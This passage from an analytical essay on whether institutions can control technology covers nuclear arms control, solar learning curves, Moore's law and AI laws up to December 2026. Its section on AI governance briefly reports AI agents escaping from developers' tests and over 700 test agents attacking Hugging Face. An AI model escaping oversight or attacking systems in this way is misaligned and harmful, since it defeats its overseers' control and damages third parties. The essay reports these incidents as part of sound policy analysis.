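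Nuclear weapons offer a huge military advantage, and conventional weapons are a poor substitute. By Barnett and colleagues' reasoning, efforts to control them should have failed. Those efforts did fail to prevent the development of nuclear weapons, but they did much better at limiting their spread. A determinist could fairly reply that American protection was a substitute for having one's own bomb. But that protection came through alliances, which are institutions.

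### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with the five from the previous section and with AI. In every column, "yes" means the condition makes control easier.

| Case | Did control hold? | Good substitute | Small or slow private gain | Few capable actors | Easy to detect | Chokepoint | Visible harm | Great powers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US, Italy) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
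| CFCs | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning, embryo editing | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Geoengineering experiments | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Challenge trials | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons | In part | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
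| Printing | Little | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Machinery exports | Little | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Encryption | Little | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training frontier AI | Open | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Copying released AI models | Open | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

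Some of the historical scores are debatable. Challenge trials get "partly" for private gain because Korzekwa doubts that vaccine makers could have captured much of the value. Printing gets "partly" for detection because Becker and colleagues describe Venetian officials searching customs houses and bookshops, but nobody could search every press in Europe. Machinery gets "partly" for a chokepoint because Britain was at first almost the only source, but its customs service was too weak to exploit this. Nuclear weapons get "yes" for a chokepoint because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make.

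Printing, machinery and encryption score badly on almost every condition, so they can't show which one mattered most. The two cases with mixed scores are more informative. The Soviet Union had a good substitute for biological weapons and had signed a treaty with its rivals, but outsiders couldn't inspect its laboratories, and control failed. Nuclear weapons promised enormous gains, but they needed rare materials that inspectors could look for, and the superpowers wanted to limit them. Control partly held. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that detection and chokepoints matter at least as much as the substitutes that Barnett and colleagues emphasise.

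Agreement among the great powers seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for control to succeed. Italy could close its reactors, and ethics boards could refuse challenge trials, without consulting anyone abroad. Such agreement matters more when a country fears that a rival will gain from its restraint.

### How AI compares

Several of the AI scores are also open to dispute:

- Substitutes. Barnett and colleagues and Drago disagree about whether tools for workers can compete with AI that does whole jobs, but an agent with safeguards is a close substitute for one without them, so the score is "partly".
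- Private gain. Korzekwa expects companies to capture more of the value from AI than they could from nuclear power or geoengineering. Epoch AI's estimate that investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year suggests that investors agree.
- Capable actors. Few companies can train a frontier model, but many more will soon be able to match today's. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips give 1.49x as much computing power per dollar, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $11 million in three years.
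- Detection. Sastry and colleagues argue that inspectors can find the large data centres that frontier training needs. Korzekwa objects that it may be hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.
- Chokepoints. ASML and TSMC give governments control over the best chips, although Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling show how much gets through. Nothing comparable exists for models that anyone can download.
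- Visible harm. The campaigners whom Oldenburg and Papyshev studied disagree about which harms matter most, and AI has had no accident that shocked the public as Chernobyl did.
- Great powers. The United States and China had agreed on no binding limit by late 2026, and Roberts and colleagues see rivalry between states as a structural barrier to one.

On these scores, training frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons. The two differ only in visible harm and great-power agreement, both of which depend more on events and politics than on the technology. Copying released models looks much more like encryption. A government would therefore have a much better chance of controlling a dangerous model before its release than after.

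But control as good as that over nuclear weapons might not be good enough for AI. Korzekwa points out that the risk from most technologies grows with how much of them people build, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Suppose 30 countries or companies could build such a system, and a control has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average only 1.5 would go ahead, which would count as a great success for arms control. Yet the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. If one is enough for a catastrophe, the control would probably fail. The same control could be very valuable if the danger grows with the number of systems, or if the delay gives others time to prepare.

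### What a dozen cases can't show

Control worked in about half of the combined cases, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it works in general, because neither list is a random sample. AI Impacts looked for restraint that worked, and Barnett and colleagues looked mainly for restraint that failed.

Successful restraint also leaves fewer traces. A government that considers a weapons programme and decides against it may keep no record, or keep the record secret. CSIS calls the deterrent effect of nuclear inspections "silent evidence" for this reason. Suppose governments tried to hold back 200 technologies and succeeded with half. If historians wrote about 80 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the successes, readers would find 80 failures and 20 successes, and would think that control works only a fifth of the time. But many abandoned technologies were not worth having, and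 counting them as successes would make institutions look stronger than they are.

Even a random sample of ten cases would be too small to estimate reliably how often control works. If control had worked in five of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19 to 81 per cent. The real cases are also not independent, since fear of nuclear weapons probably increased opposition to nuclear power.

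With seven conditions and only ten cases, a condition could also match the outcomes well by chance. Suppose someone tossed a coin to decide whether each condition was present in each case. Any given condition would have about a 5.5 per cent chance of matching the outcome in at least eight of the ten cases. The chance that at least one of the seven would match that well is 1 − 0.945⁷, or about a third. Hindsight can also bias real scores, because whoever assigns them already knows how each case ended. For example, it was easy to say that the treaty had needed inspectors after the Soviet programme came to light.

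The cases are evidence against two sweeping claims. Few states have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to believe that every country able to build a decisive weapon must do so. It is equally hard to believe that a signed treaty is enough to stop a weapons programme, because the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them.

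## Can institutions change a technology's direction, or create the trend itself?

In most of the historical cases so far, an institution tried to hold back a technology that somebody already wanted. But institutions also fund research and buy the resulting technology. If they do enough of this, government spending may partly create a trend that seems to come from the technology itself. Solar power is the best-studied example.

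### How solar panels became cheap

Making a solar panel cost $29.07 per watt in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars, according to Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. Costs fell by about 20 per cent each time the total amount ever produced doubled. The usual formula for such a learning curve is

C = C₀(Q/Q₀)⁻ᵇ,

where C is the cost per watt, Q is cumulative production, C₀ and Q₀ are their starting values, and b measures how quickly costs fall. A 20 per cent fall per doubling means that b is about 0.32, because 2⁻⁰·³² = 0.8. On logarithmic scales the curve is a straight line, which makes the decline look automatic. But Q grows only if people buy panels, and for decades most buyers could get cheaper electricity elsewhere.

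Governments created much of the demand for solar panels. In Hear This Idea's *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, the energy researcher describes how several countries contributed in turn. The United States spent heavily on research after the 1973 oil crisis, then cut its solar research budget by 90 per cent in 1981. Japan later gave households rebates for buying panels. Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, and Chinese companies built factories to supply the German market. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* adds that Chinese local governments backed these exporters first. Beijing created a large home market only after the financial crisis led European governments to cut their subsidies. Institutions had a lot of influence on solar power's development, although no government planned the whole sequence.

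To measure the causes, Kavlak and colleagues wrote a formula for a panel's cost, with variables such as its efficiency, the silicon it needs and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each variable had contributed. For example, average efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent between 1980 and 2001. A panel's cost per watt is inversely proportional to its efficiency, so the contribution is roughly the average cost over the period, about $12.30 on a logarithmic average, multiplied by ln(13/8). That gives $6 of the $25 fall. Finally, they attributed each change to research, scale or routine experience:

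| Cause | Share of the fall in cost, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 22% |
| Routine manufacturing experience | 7% |
| Other, such as cheap silicon from the chip industry | 12% |

They estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60 per cent of the decline. This includes all the gains from scale and experience, and half of those from research, because companies paid for about half of the research. If private research had achieved nothing, the share would still be about a third.

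The 60 per cent figure counts all of the market's growth as an effect of policy, which overstates policy's role. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) uses a model of panel makers and buyers to estimate that, without subsidies, people would have installed 78 per cent less solar power between 2010 and 2015, so about a fifth of the market would have existed anyway. However, the 60 per cent figure also leaves out publicly funded research, which understates institutions' contribution.

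A learning curve alone can't show that production lowers costs. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) explain in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cheaper products sell better, so cost and production would move together even if production had no effect on cost. And when production grows steadily, nobody can separate its effect from that of time. They therefore studied American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the battlefield and rose and fell sharply. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Across several datasets, one with over 500 products, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to a general trend over time, though the effect varied a lot between products.

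Suppose subsidies quadruple the cumulative production of solar panels. If production experience causes the whole cost decline in the learning curve, costs fall by 36 per cent. If it causes half of the decline, as it did for the average wartime product, costs still fall by 20 per cent, which is a large effect for a policy that only funds purchases.

More direct evidence comes from China, where 43 of 358 cities had adopted solar subsidies by 2020. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared these cities with others whose solar industries had followed similar trends. Subsidies raised solar patenting by an average of 64 per cent. Some of this increase might have come from business moving between cities, so the researchers built a model that accounted for such moves. They concluded that the subsidies explain about half of the fall in solar prices. This estimate can't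 be added to Kavlak and colleagues' 60 per cent, because the two studies cover different periods and compare what happened with different hypothetical scenarios.

Cheap solar power was physically possible and would probably have arrived eventually. But Nemet thinks it could have come 15 to 20 years sooner if governments had not neglected it for long periods. If cheap panels had been available when China's economy began to grow faster around 2002, China might have built fewer coal plants. A change in timing can therefore have effects for as long as those plants operate.

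Solar power also shows how a country can change a technology's course without first reaching an agreement with its rivals. German subsidies led to innovation that increased solar installation, and Gerarden estimates that 86 per cent of this increase took place outside Germany. Germany paid a lot for benefits that mostly went to other countries, which is a reason for governments to share the cost. But those countries didn't have to trust Germany or exercise restraint, because they bought the panels for their lower price. Competition makes it hard for one country to hold back a useful technology, but it can help spread an alternative that a government has made cheap.

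### Moore's law as a forecast and a target

People often cite Moore's law as an example of a technological trend that nobody controls. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades.

Governments were also the first big customers for integrated circuits. The Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft needed small, light computers, and their builders could pay far more than commercial buyers. The American government bought essentially all the integrated circuits produced in 1962. By 1968 its share was a little over a third, and the average price had fallen from about $50 to little more than $2. Commercial buyers would surely have wanted chips eventually, so government purchases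 probably made the trend start earlier rather than creating it.

The prediction also affected what companies did. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore first wrote it in an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the latest chips. Mollick (2006) traces how it became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came to agree, saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

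The mechanism is coordination, because a new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and design software from different companies. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is ready two years early and loses its customers if it is two years late, so each company wants to be ready when it expects the others to be. From the early 1990s the American industry association published shared roadmaps with target dates for each generation, and an international version followed. The government also paid about half the early budget of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers that helped organise this work.

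But setting a target doesn't make it achievable. In the early 2000s Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but they overheated, and speeds levelled off at less than half that. Competition also affected the pace of progress. In the late 1990s it pushed chipmakers to move from a new generation every three years to one every two, ahead of their own roadmap. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* reasonably argues that materials limit how fast engineers can shrink a circuit, but that within those limits the pace depends on demand and on what influential people announce. Without the roadmaps, progress might have been slower or more wasteful, but nobody has measured by how much.

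On his blog, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes a curve of past speed records that pointed to a Moon landing decades before most experts expected one. He asks whether such curves are self-fulfilling or reveal a deep trend in technology. The Moon landing is poor evidence for a deep trend, because governments paid for the rockets. After the last Apollo mission in 1972, the money ran out, and nobody landed on the Moon for more than fifty years.

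### Momentum and the best time to intervene

If institutions can shape a trend, their timing matters. The historian Thomas Hughes, in an essay in the 1994 collection that reprinted Heilbroner's, argued that society shapes young technological systems more than they shape society, and that the balance reverses as they grow. He called this technological momentum. It comes from factories, trained staff, laws and careers that depend on the system. During the First World War, for example, the American government began a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to power nitrate production for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and engineers and politicians looked for another use for it rather than waste it. In 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power system.

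Technological momentum is a reason to act early, but David Collingridge explained why that is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how it should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct later, and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

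Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology will need a major change. The change would cost 100 if the technology is rigid and 30 if designers have made it flexible, and flexibility costs 10 at the start. The expected saving is 0.2 × 70 = 14, so flexibility is worth buying. If the chance were only 10 per cent, the expected saving would be 7, which is less than the initial cost.

AI is partly entrenched, because companies, investors and local economies now depend on continued spending on its infrastructure. But the same data centre can run an assistant or a fully autonomous agent, so the investment commits the world to a lot of computing more than to any one way of using it. The uses will become harder to change once companies have redesigned jobs around agents and stopped training junior staff. For now, a rule about how agents work would probably cost much less than a rule that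 leaves half the data centres idle, though governments know less now than they will later about which rule they need.

### How a temporary policy can have a lasting effect

Economists have a more precise account of why early policy matters. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous modelled an economy that can use a clean or a dirty technology. It works like this:

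1. Researchers choose which of the two to improve, and go where they expect more profit.
2. Each improvement builds on earlier ones, so the same effort adds more to the more advanced technology.
3. If the two are good substitutes, the more advanced one also has the larger market, which attracts still more researchers.
4. The dirty technology starts ahead, so without a policy it attracts the research and its lead grows.
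5. A large enough subsidy for clean research, or tax on dirty production, moves researchers to the clean side.
6. Once the clean technology has overtaken the dirty one, researchers stay without the subsidy.

A simplified version puts the profit from clean research relative to dirty research at

R = (1 + s)(A_c/A_d)ᵐ,

where A_c and A_d measure how advanced the two technologies are, s is the subsidy rate, and m is positive if they are good substitutes. Researchers work on the clean technology when R is above 1. Let m be 1 and suppose the clean technology is half as advanced. A 50 per cent subsidy then gives R = 0.75 and changes nothing, while a subsidy just above 100 per cent moves all the research. If the clean technology then improves by 10 per cent a year while the other stands still, it catches up in a little over seven years and the subsidy can end. If the government waits ten years while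 the dirty technology improves by 10 per cent a year, it will need a subsidy of over 400 per cent, and catching up will take about 17 years.

When the two technologies are poor substitutes, m is negative and research tends to return to whichever is behind, so a temporary policy has no lasting effect on the direction of research. This complicates Barnett and colleagues' substitutes test, because in the model a temporary policy can change the path permanently only if the technologies are good substitutes. If they are only moderately close substitutes, ending the use of the dirty technology may still require a longer-lasting tax.

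Aghion, Hémous and three colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They counted patents for clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and for the internal combustion engine, from about 3,400 companies and inventors across 80 countries. A change in the oil price moves fuel prices everywhere at once, so a comparison over time would mix the effect of fuel prices with other trends. The researchers therefore calculated a separate tax-inclusive fuel price for each company, weighting countries' prices according to where it had patented in earlier years. A company that relied on a high-tax market thus faced a different price from one that relied on the United States.

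A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. As the theory predicts, companies with more clean patents in the past went on to file more clean patents, and the same was true of dirty ones. This is good evidence that fuel prices, which governments can raise through taxes, change the direction of invention. The evidence that a temporary tax would be enough is weaker, because habit and skill also keep companies doing what they have done before, and no government in the study tested such a tax.

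### Choosing which AI comes first

Drago and Dafoe both favour differential technological development, a term Nick Bostrom introduced. This approach can change which technology comes first without stopping either. If a new way of attacking power grids is five years away and the defence is seven years away, doubling the pace of work on the defence would make it ready a year and a half before the attack.

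Drago considers renewable energy one of the best examples. He also argues that harmful technologies create "countermarkets", in which people pay for protection, and expects workers to pay for tools that keep them competitive with AI agents. But he thinks this has to happen while ordinary people still have money. If enough of them lose their jobs first, tools for workers may become uncompetitive and stay that way.

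Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, described a similar danger in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Automation uses AI to do what people already do, while augmentation uses it to help them do new things. The trap is that automation reduces workers' bargaining power, so they might end up poor and unable to change the rules that keep them poor. He thinks researchers, managers and governments all favour automation too much. Copying a human skill gives researchers a clear goal, replacing one task at a time is easier for managers than redesigning a business, and American taxes are much higher on labour than on equipment.

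Taxes can lead a company to automate a job even when a worker would use fewer resources. In an invented example, a worker costs $90,000 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $100,000. With a 25 per cent tax on labour and 5 per cent on equipment, the company would pay $112,500 for the worker and $105,000 for the machine, so it automates the job, although this uses $10,000 more of society's resources. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, notes that Acemoglu calls this "so-so automation", meaning technology good enough to replace workers but not to raise productivity much. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose taxing labour and equipment more equally and subsidising technology that helps workers, citing renewable energy as a precedent.

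The precedent may not apply well to AI, because a better language model improves both assistants and agents, whereas a better battery does nothing for a petrol engine. In the simple model above, suppose research on the favoured technology improves it by 10 per cent a year and its rival by 8 per cent. Closing the gap then takes about 38 years instead of seven. Subsidising AI research in general would therefore do little to favour assistance. A policy would have to focus on what the two don't share, such as product design, how companies train models to work with people, and taxes on their use.

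### Whether full automation wins in the end

Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to replace assistance in the long run, and the history of chess supports their prediction. For some years after Kasparov's defeat, strong players working with computers could beat computers alone. Chess programs are now so good that a human partner is more likely to weaken their play than improve it.

Research on other tasks supports this. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, it should be better than people at more tasks. However, the combination did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions, and few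 of the experiments let people redesign the work around the AI.

Brynjolfsson's evidence for the other side is mostly about the past. He and his colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, but they did this before today's AI agents existed. He also points out that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Earlier machines created new jobs partly because they couldn't do those jobs, but AI might be able to do the new ones.

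Even if a job will eventually be fully automated, policy can affect when. Suppose that having a person check each piece of an agent's work costs $20, and that each mistake the person would catch costs $1,000. Leaving the person out is cheaper once such mistakes occur less than 2 per cent of the time. If the law lets the company pass half the damage on to its customers, the company will stop checking once the rate falls below 4 per cent. Liability rules therefore affect both when a job becomes fully automated and how many mistakes the public bears. But if AI systems become so reliable that checking catches almost nothing, no modest tax or liability rule will keep a person in the job, and a government that still wants a person there will have to require one.

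## What have laws and public bodies changed in AI so far, and why not more?

Liability rules and required human checks take effect when somebody uses an AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of AI's benefits and harms also arise when it is used. They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They reject technological determinism and expect institutions to keep shaping AI.

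"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes invention (a new method, such as the language model), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use the product) and diffusion (its spread through society). Invention can be fast, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around production lines.

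Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the danger of moving faster. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases.

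If they are right, laws and regulators should affect how people use AI sooner than they affect what laboratories invent. But many of the things that slow adoption have nothing to do with governance. A firm may adopt AI slowly because its staff are used to other ways of working, or because nobody has written down what they know. And Epic's tool had already reached hospitals when its failures came to light. Slow adoption gives institutions time to act, but it isn't evidence that they have done so.

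### How the argument has held up

In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has since spread quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that nearly 53 per cent of the population had adopted it within three years of launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also ranks AI among the most quickly adopted technologies in history.

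Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this comparison and objected that a computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little to try, and that counting users ignores how much each person uses the technology. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* partly supports the second point. Adoption reached 62 per cent in May 2026, but only a quarter of users, or roughly 15 per cent of everyone surveyed, used the tools every day. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called adoption "surprisingly slow", though he has a commercial interest in speeding it up.

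The economic forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" has held up fairly well so far. In the newsletter of the same name, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that American unemployment and growth still look normal. But Stanford HAI sees signs that the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI are losing out.

The claim about risk looks weaker. In July 2026 more than 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. No customer had adopted the agents, so none of the factors that slow adoption applied. Two months earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted the related point that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work.

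They still oppose what they call extraordinary measures, such as barring a company from releasing a model because somebody might misuse it. They argue that adversaries could match the best models within months, so such limits would keep losing their effect. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society, but this requires governments to be good at ordinary policymaking. They blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for making drastic measures look attractive, so on their account the obstacle is at least partly political.

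### What European rules have changed

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal questions three weeks later. In November it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests.

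Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had filed the incident reports that the law requires. But she also said, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The law has given officials information they might not otherwise have had, but that information is far from complete.

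It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month. The Commission could fine them up to 3 per cent of annual sales, but by then it had only asked questions.

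Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused in July 2025. The signatures are weak evidence that the code changed how developers behave, because the leading ones had already published safety policies and let outsiders test some of their models before it existed. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to check these claims, including how much compute a company used.

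The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, have had even less effect. They were due to apply in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, they can affect only how companies prepare.

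Older European laws have had clearer effects. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. That summer Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator said Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy. Bard reached the EU in July, nearly four months after its US launch.

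Britain kept almost the same data-protection law when it left the EU, yet Google launched Bard there in March, on the same day as in the United States. The delay in the EU seems to have come more from one regulator's demands than from the wording of the law.

Other changes are harder to credit to one institution. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X after users of its AI tool, Grok, made sexualised images of real people. X had already restricted the feature. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's regulator had opened an investigation, and there was a public outcry, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these pressures.

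On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta the same day how they keep such apps off their services. It will take some months to learn whether the apps disappear or move to sites that the EU can't easily reach.

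### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Most of the companies it covers had already published something similar, so the immediate change was small. The law mainly affects what companies do later, because they can now be fined for breaking inconvenient promises they could once have quietly dropped. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had broken the law might hurt it more. Nobody knows which promises companies would have dropped without the law, so its influence is hard to measure.

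New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers but does not take effect until January 2027. Companies may have begun to prepare for it by December 2026.

A more visible example is Illinois, which in August 2025 banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The makers of Ash, a therapy app, stopped offering it there and told users in the state to complain to their legislators. They also pointed out that general chatbots, which many people use for the same purpose, remained available. The law changed where one company offered its product, but it may have had much less effect on how many people in Illinois confide in AI.

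### Tests by public institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models that developers let them examine. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. American testers had found a way to take control of a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, which acts online for the user, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Anthropic said that one attack the institutes discovered had led it to restructure its safeguards.

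These fixes are among the best-documented effects of any public body on frontier AI, because the company itself connected each fix to an institute's earlier finding. They changed the form of the products. However, a count of fixes exaggerates the institutes' influence, because companies look for flaws too. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws, the company's own testers would find eight of them, and an institute independently finds five. On average, the company would have missed only one of those five.

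That one flaw might still be very important, and companies may test more carefully when they expect outsiders to check. But the institutes depend on the companies' consent. The British think tank Chatham House says most regulators lack the computing power to assess frontier models themselves and rely on voluntary access or on what developers report. An institute that could delay a release would have more influence, but companies would also have more reason to deny it access.

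### China's rule on human-like AI

On 15 July 2026 China introduced rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that a provider must not design its service to make users emotionally dependent on it, whatever their age. The provider must also suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and may not offer children a virtual partner or relative. The rules exempt ordinary work assistants and customer-service bots.

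ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are China's two most popular AI apps, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. On 4 July both companies told users they would remove custom AI characters on the day the rules took effect, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Tencent had removed the feature from its assistant in June. Some users had spent years talking to a character modelled on a dead relative, and had less than two weeks to save what they could.

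Three competitors removed the same popular feature within about two weeks, just before a legal deadline, so the rules almost certainly caused the removals. But the rules didn't clearly require them. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that regulators hadn't yet published detailed standards, so the companies couldn't tell how to comply. To be safe, they seem to have removed more than the law required.

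The effect on people's lives is much less certain. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters, and many smaller apps carried on. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that it "may" verify ages. If most users moved there, the rules mainly changed which app they use for AI companions. But people now have to look for a companion instead of coming across one in an app they use for homework or work, which might keep some from starting.

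### Which outcomes changed

The table gives a judgement on each of these measures as of December 2026.

| Measure | Outcome changed | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection action on ChatGPT and Bard | When, and in Italy also the form | Very sure |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Form, slightly | Unsure, because companies did much of this already |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | None directly | Sure, because they don't apply yet |
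| California's SB 53 | Form, slightly | Unsure |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Use | Sure for specialised apps, unsure for therapy by chatbot |
| Tests by public institutes | Form | Sure about the fixes, less sure that companies would have missed the flaws |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Form, and perhaps use | Very sure for the main apps, unsure for total use |

None of these measures determined whether a kind of AI would arrive, and the delays lasted weeks or months. This fits both the steering view and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions would influence products and how they are used. But hardly any of these measures were meant to stop a technology from arriving, so we can't tell from them what would happen if a government tried.

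### Measures of governance as a whole

A list of cases might leave out important ones, so some researchers have tried to measure AI governance more systematically. In 2026 one analyst scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies against 29 kinds of risk. A document scored 0 for a risk it left out, 1 for a risk it only mentioned, 2 if it contained some measures against the risk, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and only about 2 per cent of the scores were 3s.

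Documents with a narrow purpose pull that average down, even if they deal well with the risks they cover. A law that scored 3, the maximum, on six of the 29 risks and 0 on the others would average 18/29, or 0.62. So 21 excellent but specialised laws could average about the same as 21 vague declarations. It is more worrying that the analyst found eleven risks that almost none of the documents covered, including how governments would coordinate in an AI crisis. Company policies scored higher than the AI Act on keeping AI under control (2.3 for Anthropic's, 1.3 for the Act), but none earned a 3, because nobody outside the companies can enforce them.

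The scores also depend on one person's reading, and they rate what is written in documents, not how anyone behaves. They can therefore understate the effect of laws that aren't about AI, such as the data-protection law Italy used to force changes to ChatGPT, which never mentions artificial intelligence. They can also overstate a document's effect, because it can earn points for duties that nobody will have to follow until December 2027.

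According to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, the number of witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share grew from 13 to 37 per cent, making it the largest group, while academics' share fell to 15 per cent. Hearings don't necessarily change what companies do, so these figures are better evidence of whom politicians listen to than of any effect on companies.

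According to the report, the American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, 14 times as much. Governments were the first big customers for computer chips and created much of the market for solar panels, but they have no comparable role in AI today. They would find it hard to steer AI through their purchases unless they spent much more.

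### Politics or technology

If technology makes governance weak, governments in similar positions should make similar choices, and changes of leader or lobbying should matter little. If political choices make it weak, the rules should vary with who holds office and whom they listen to.

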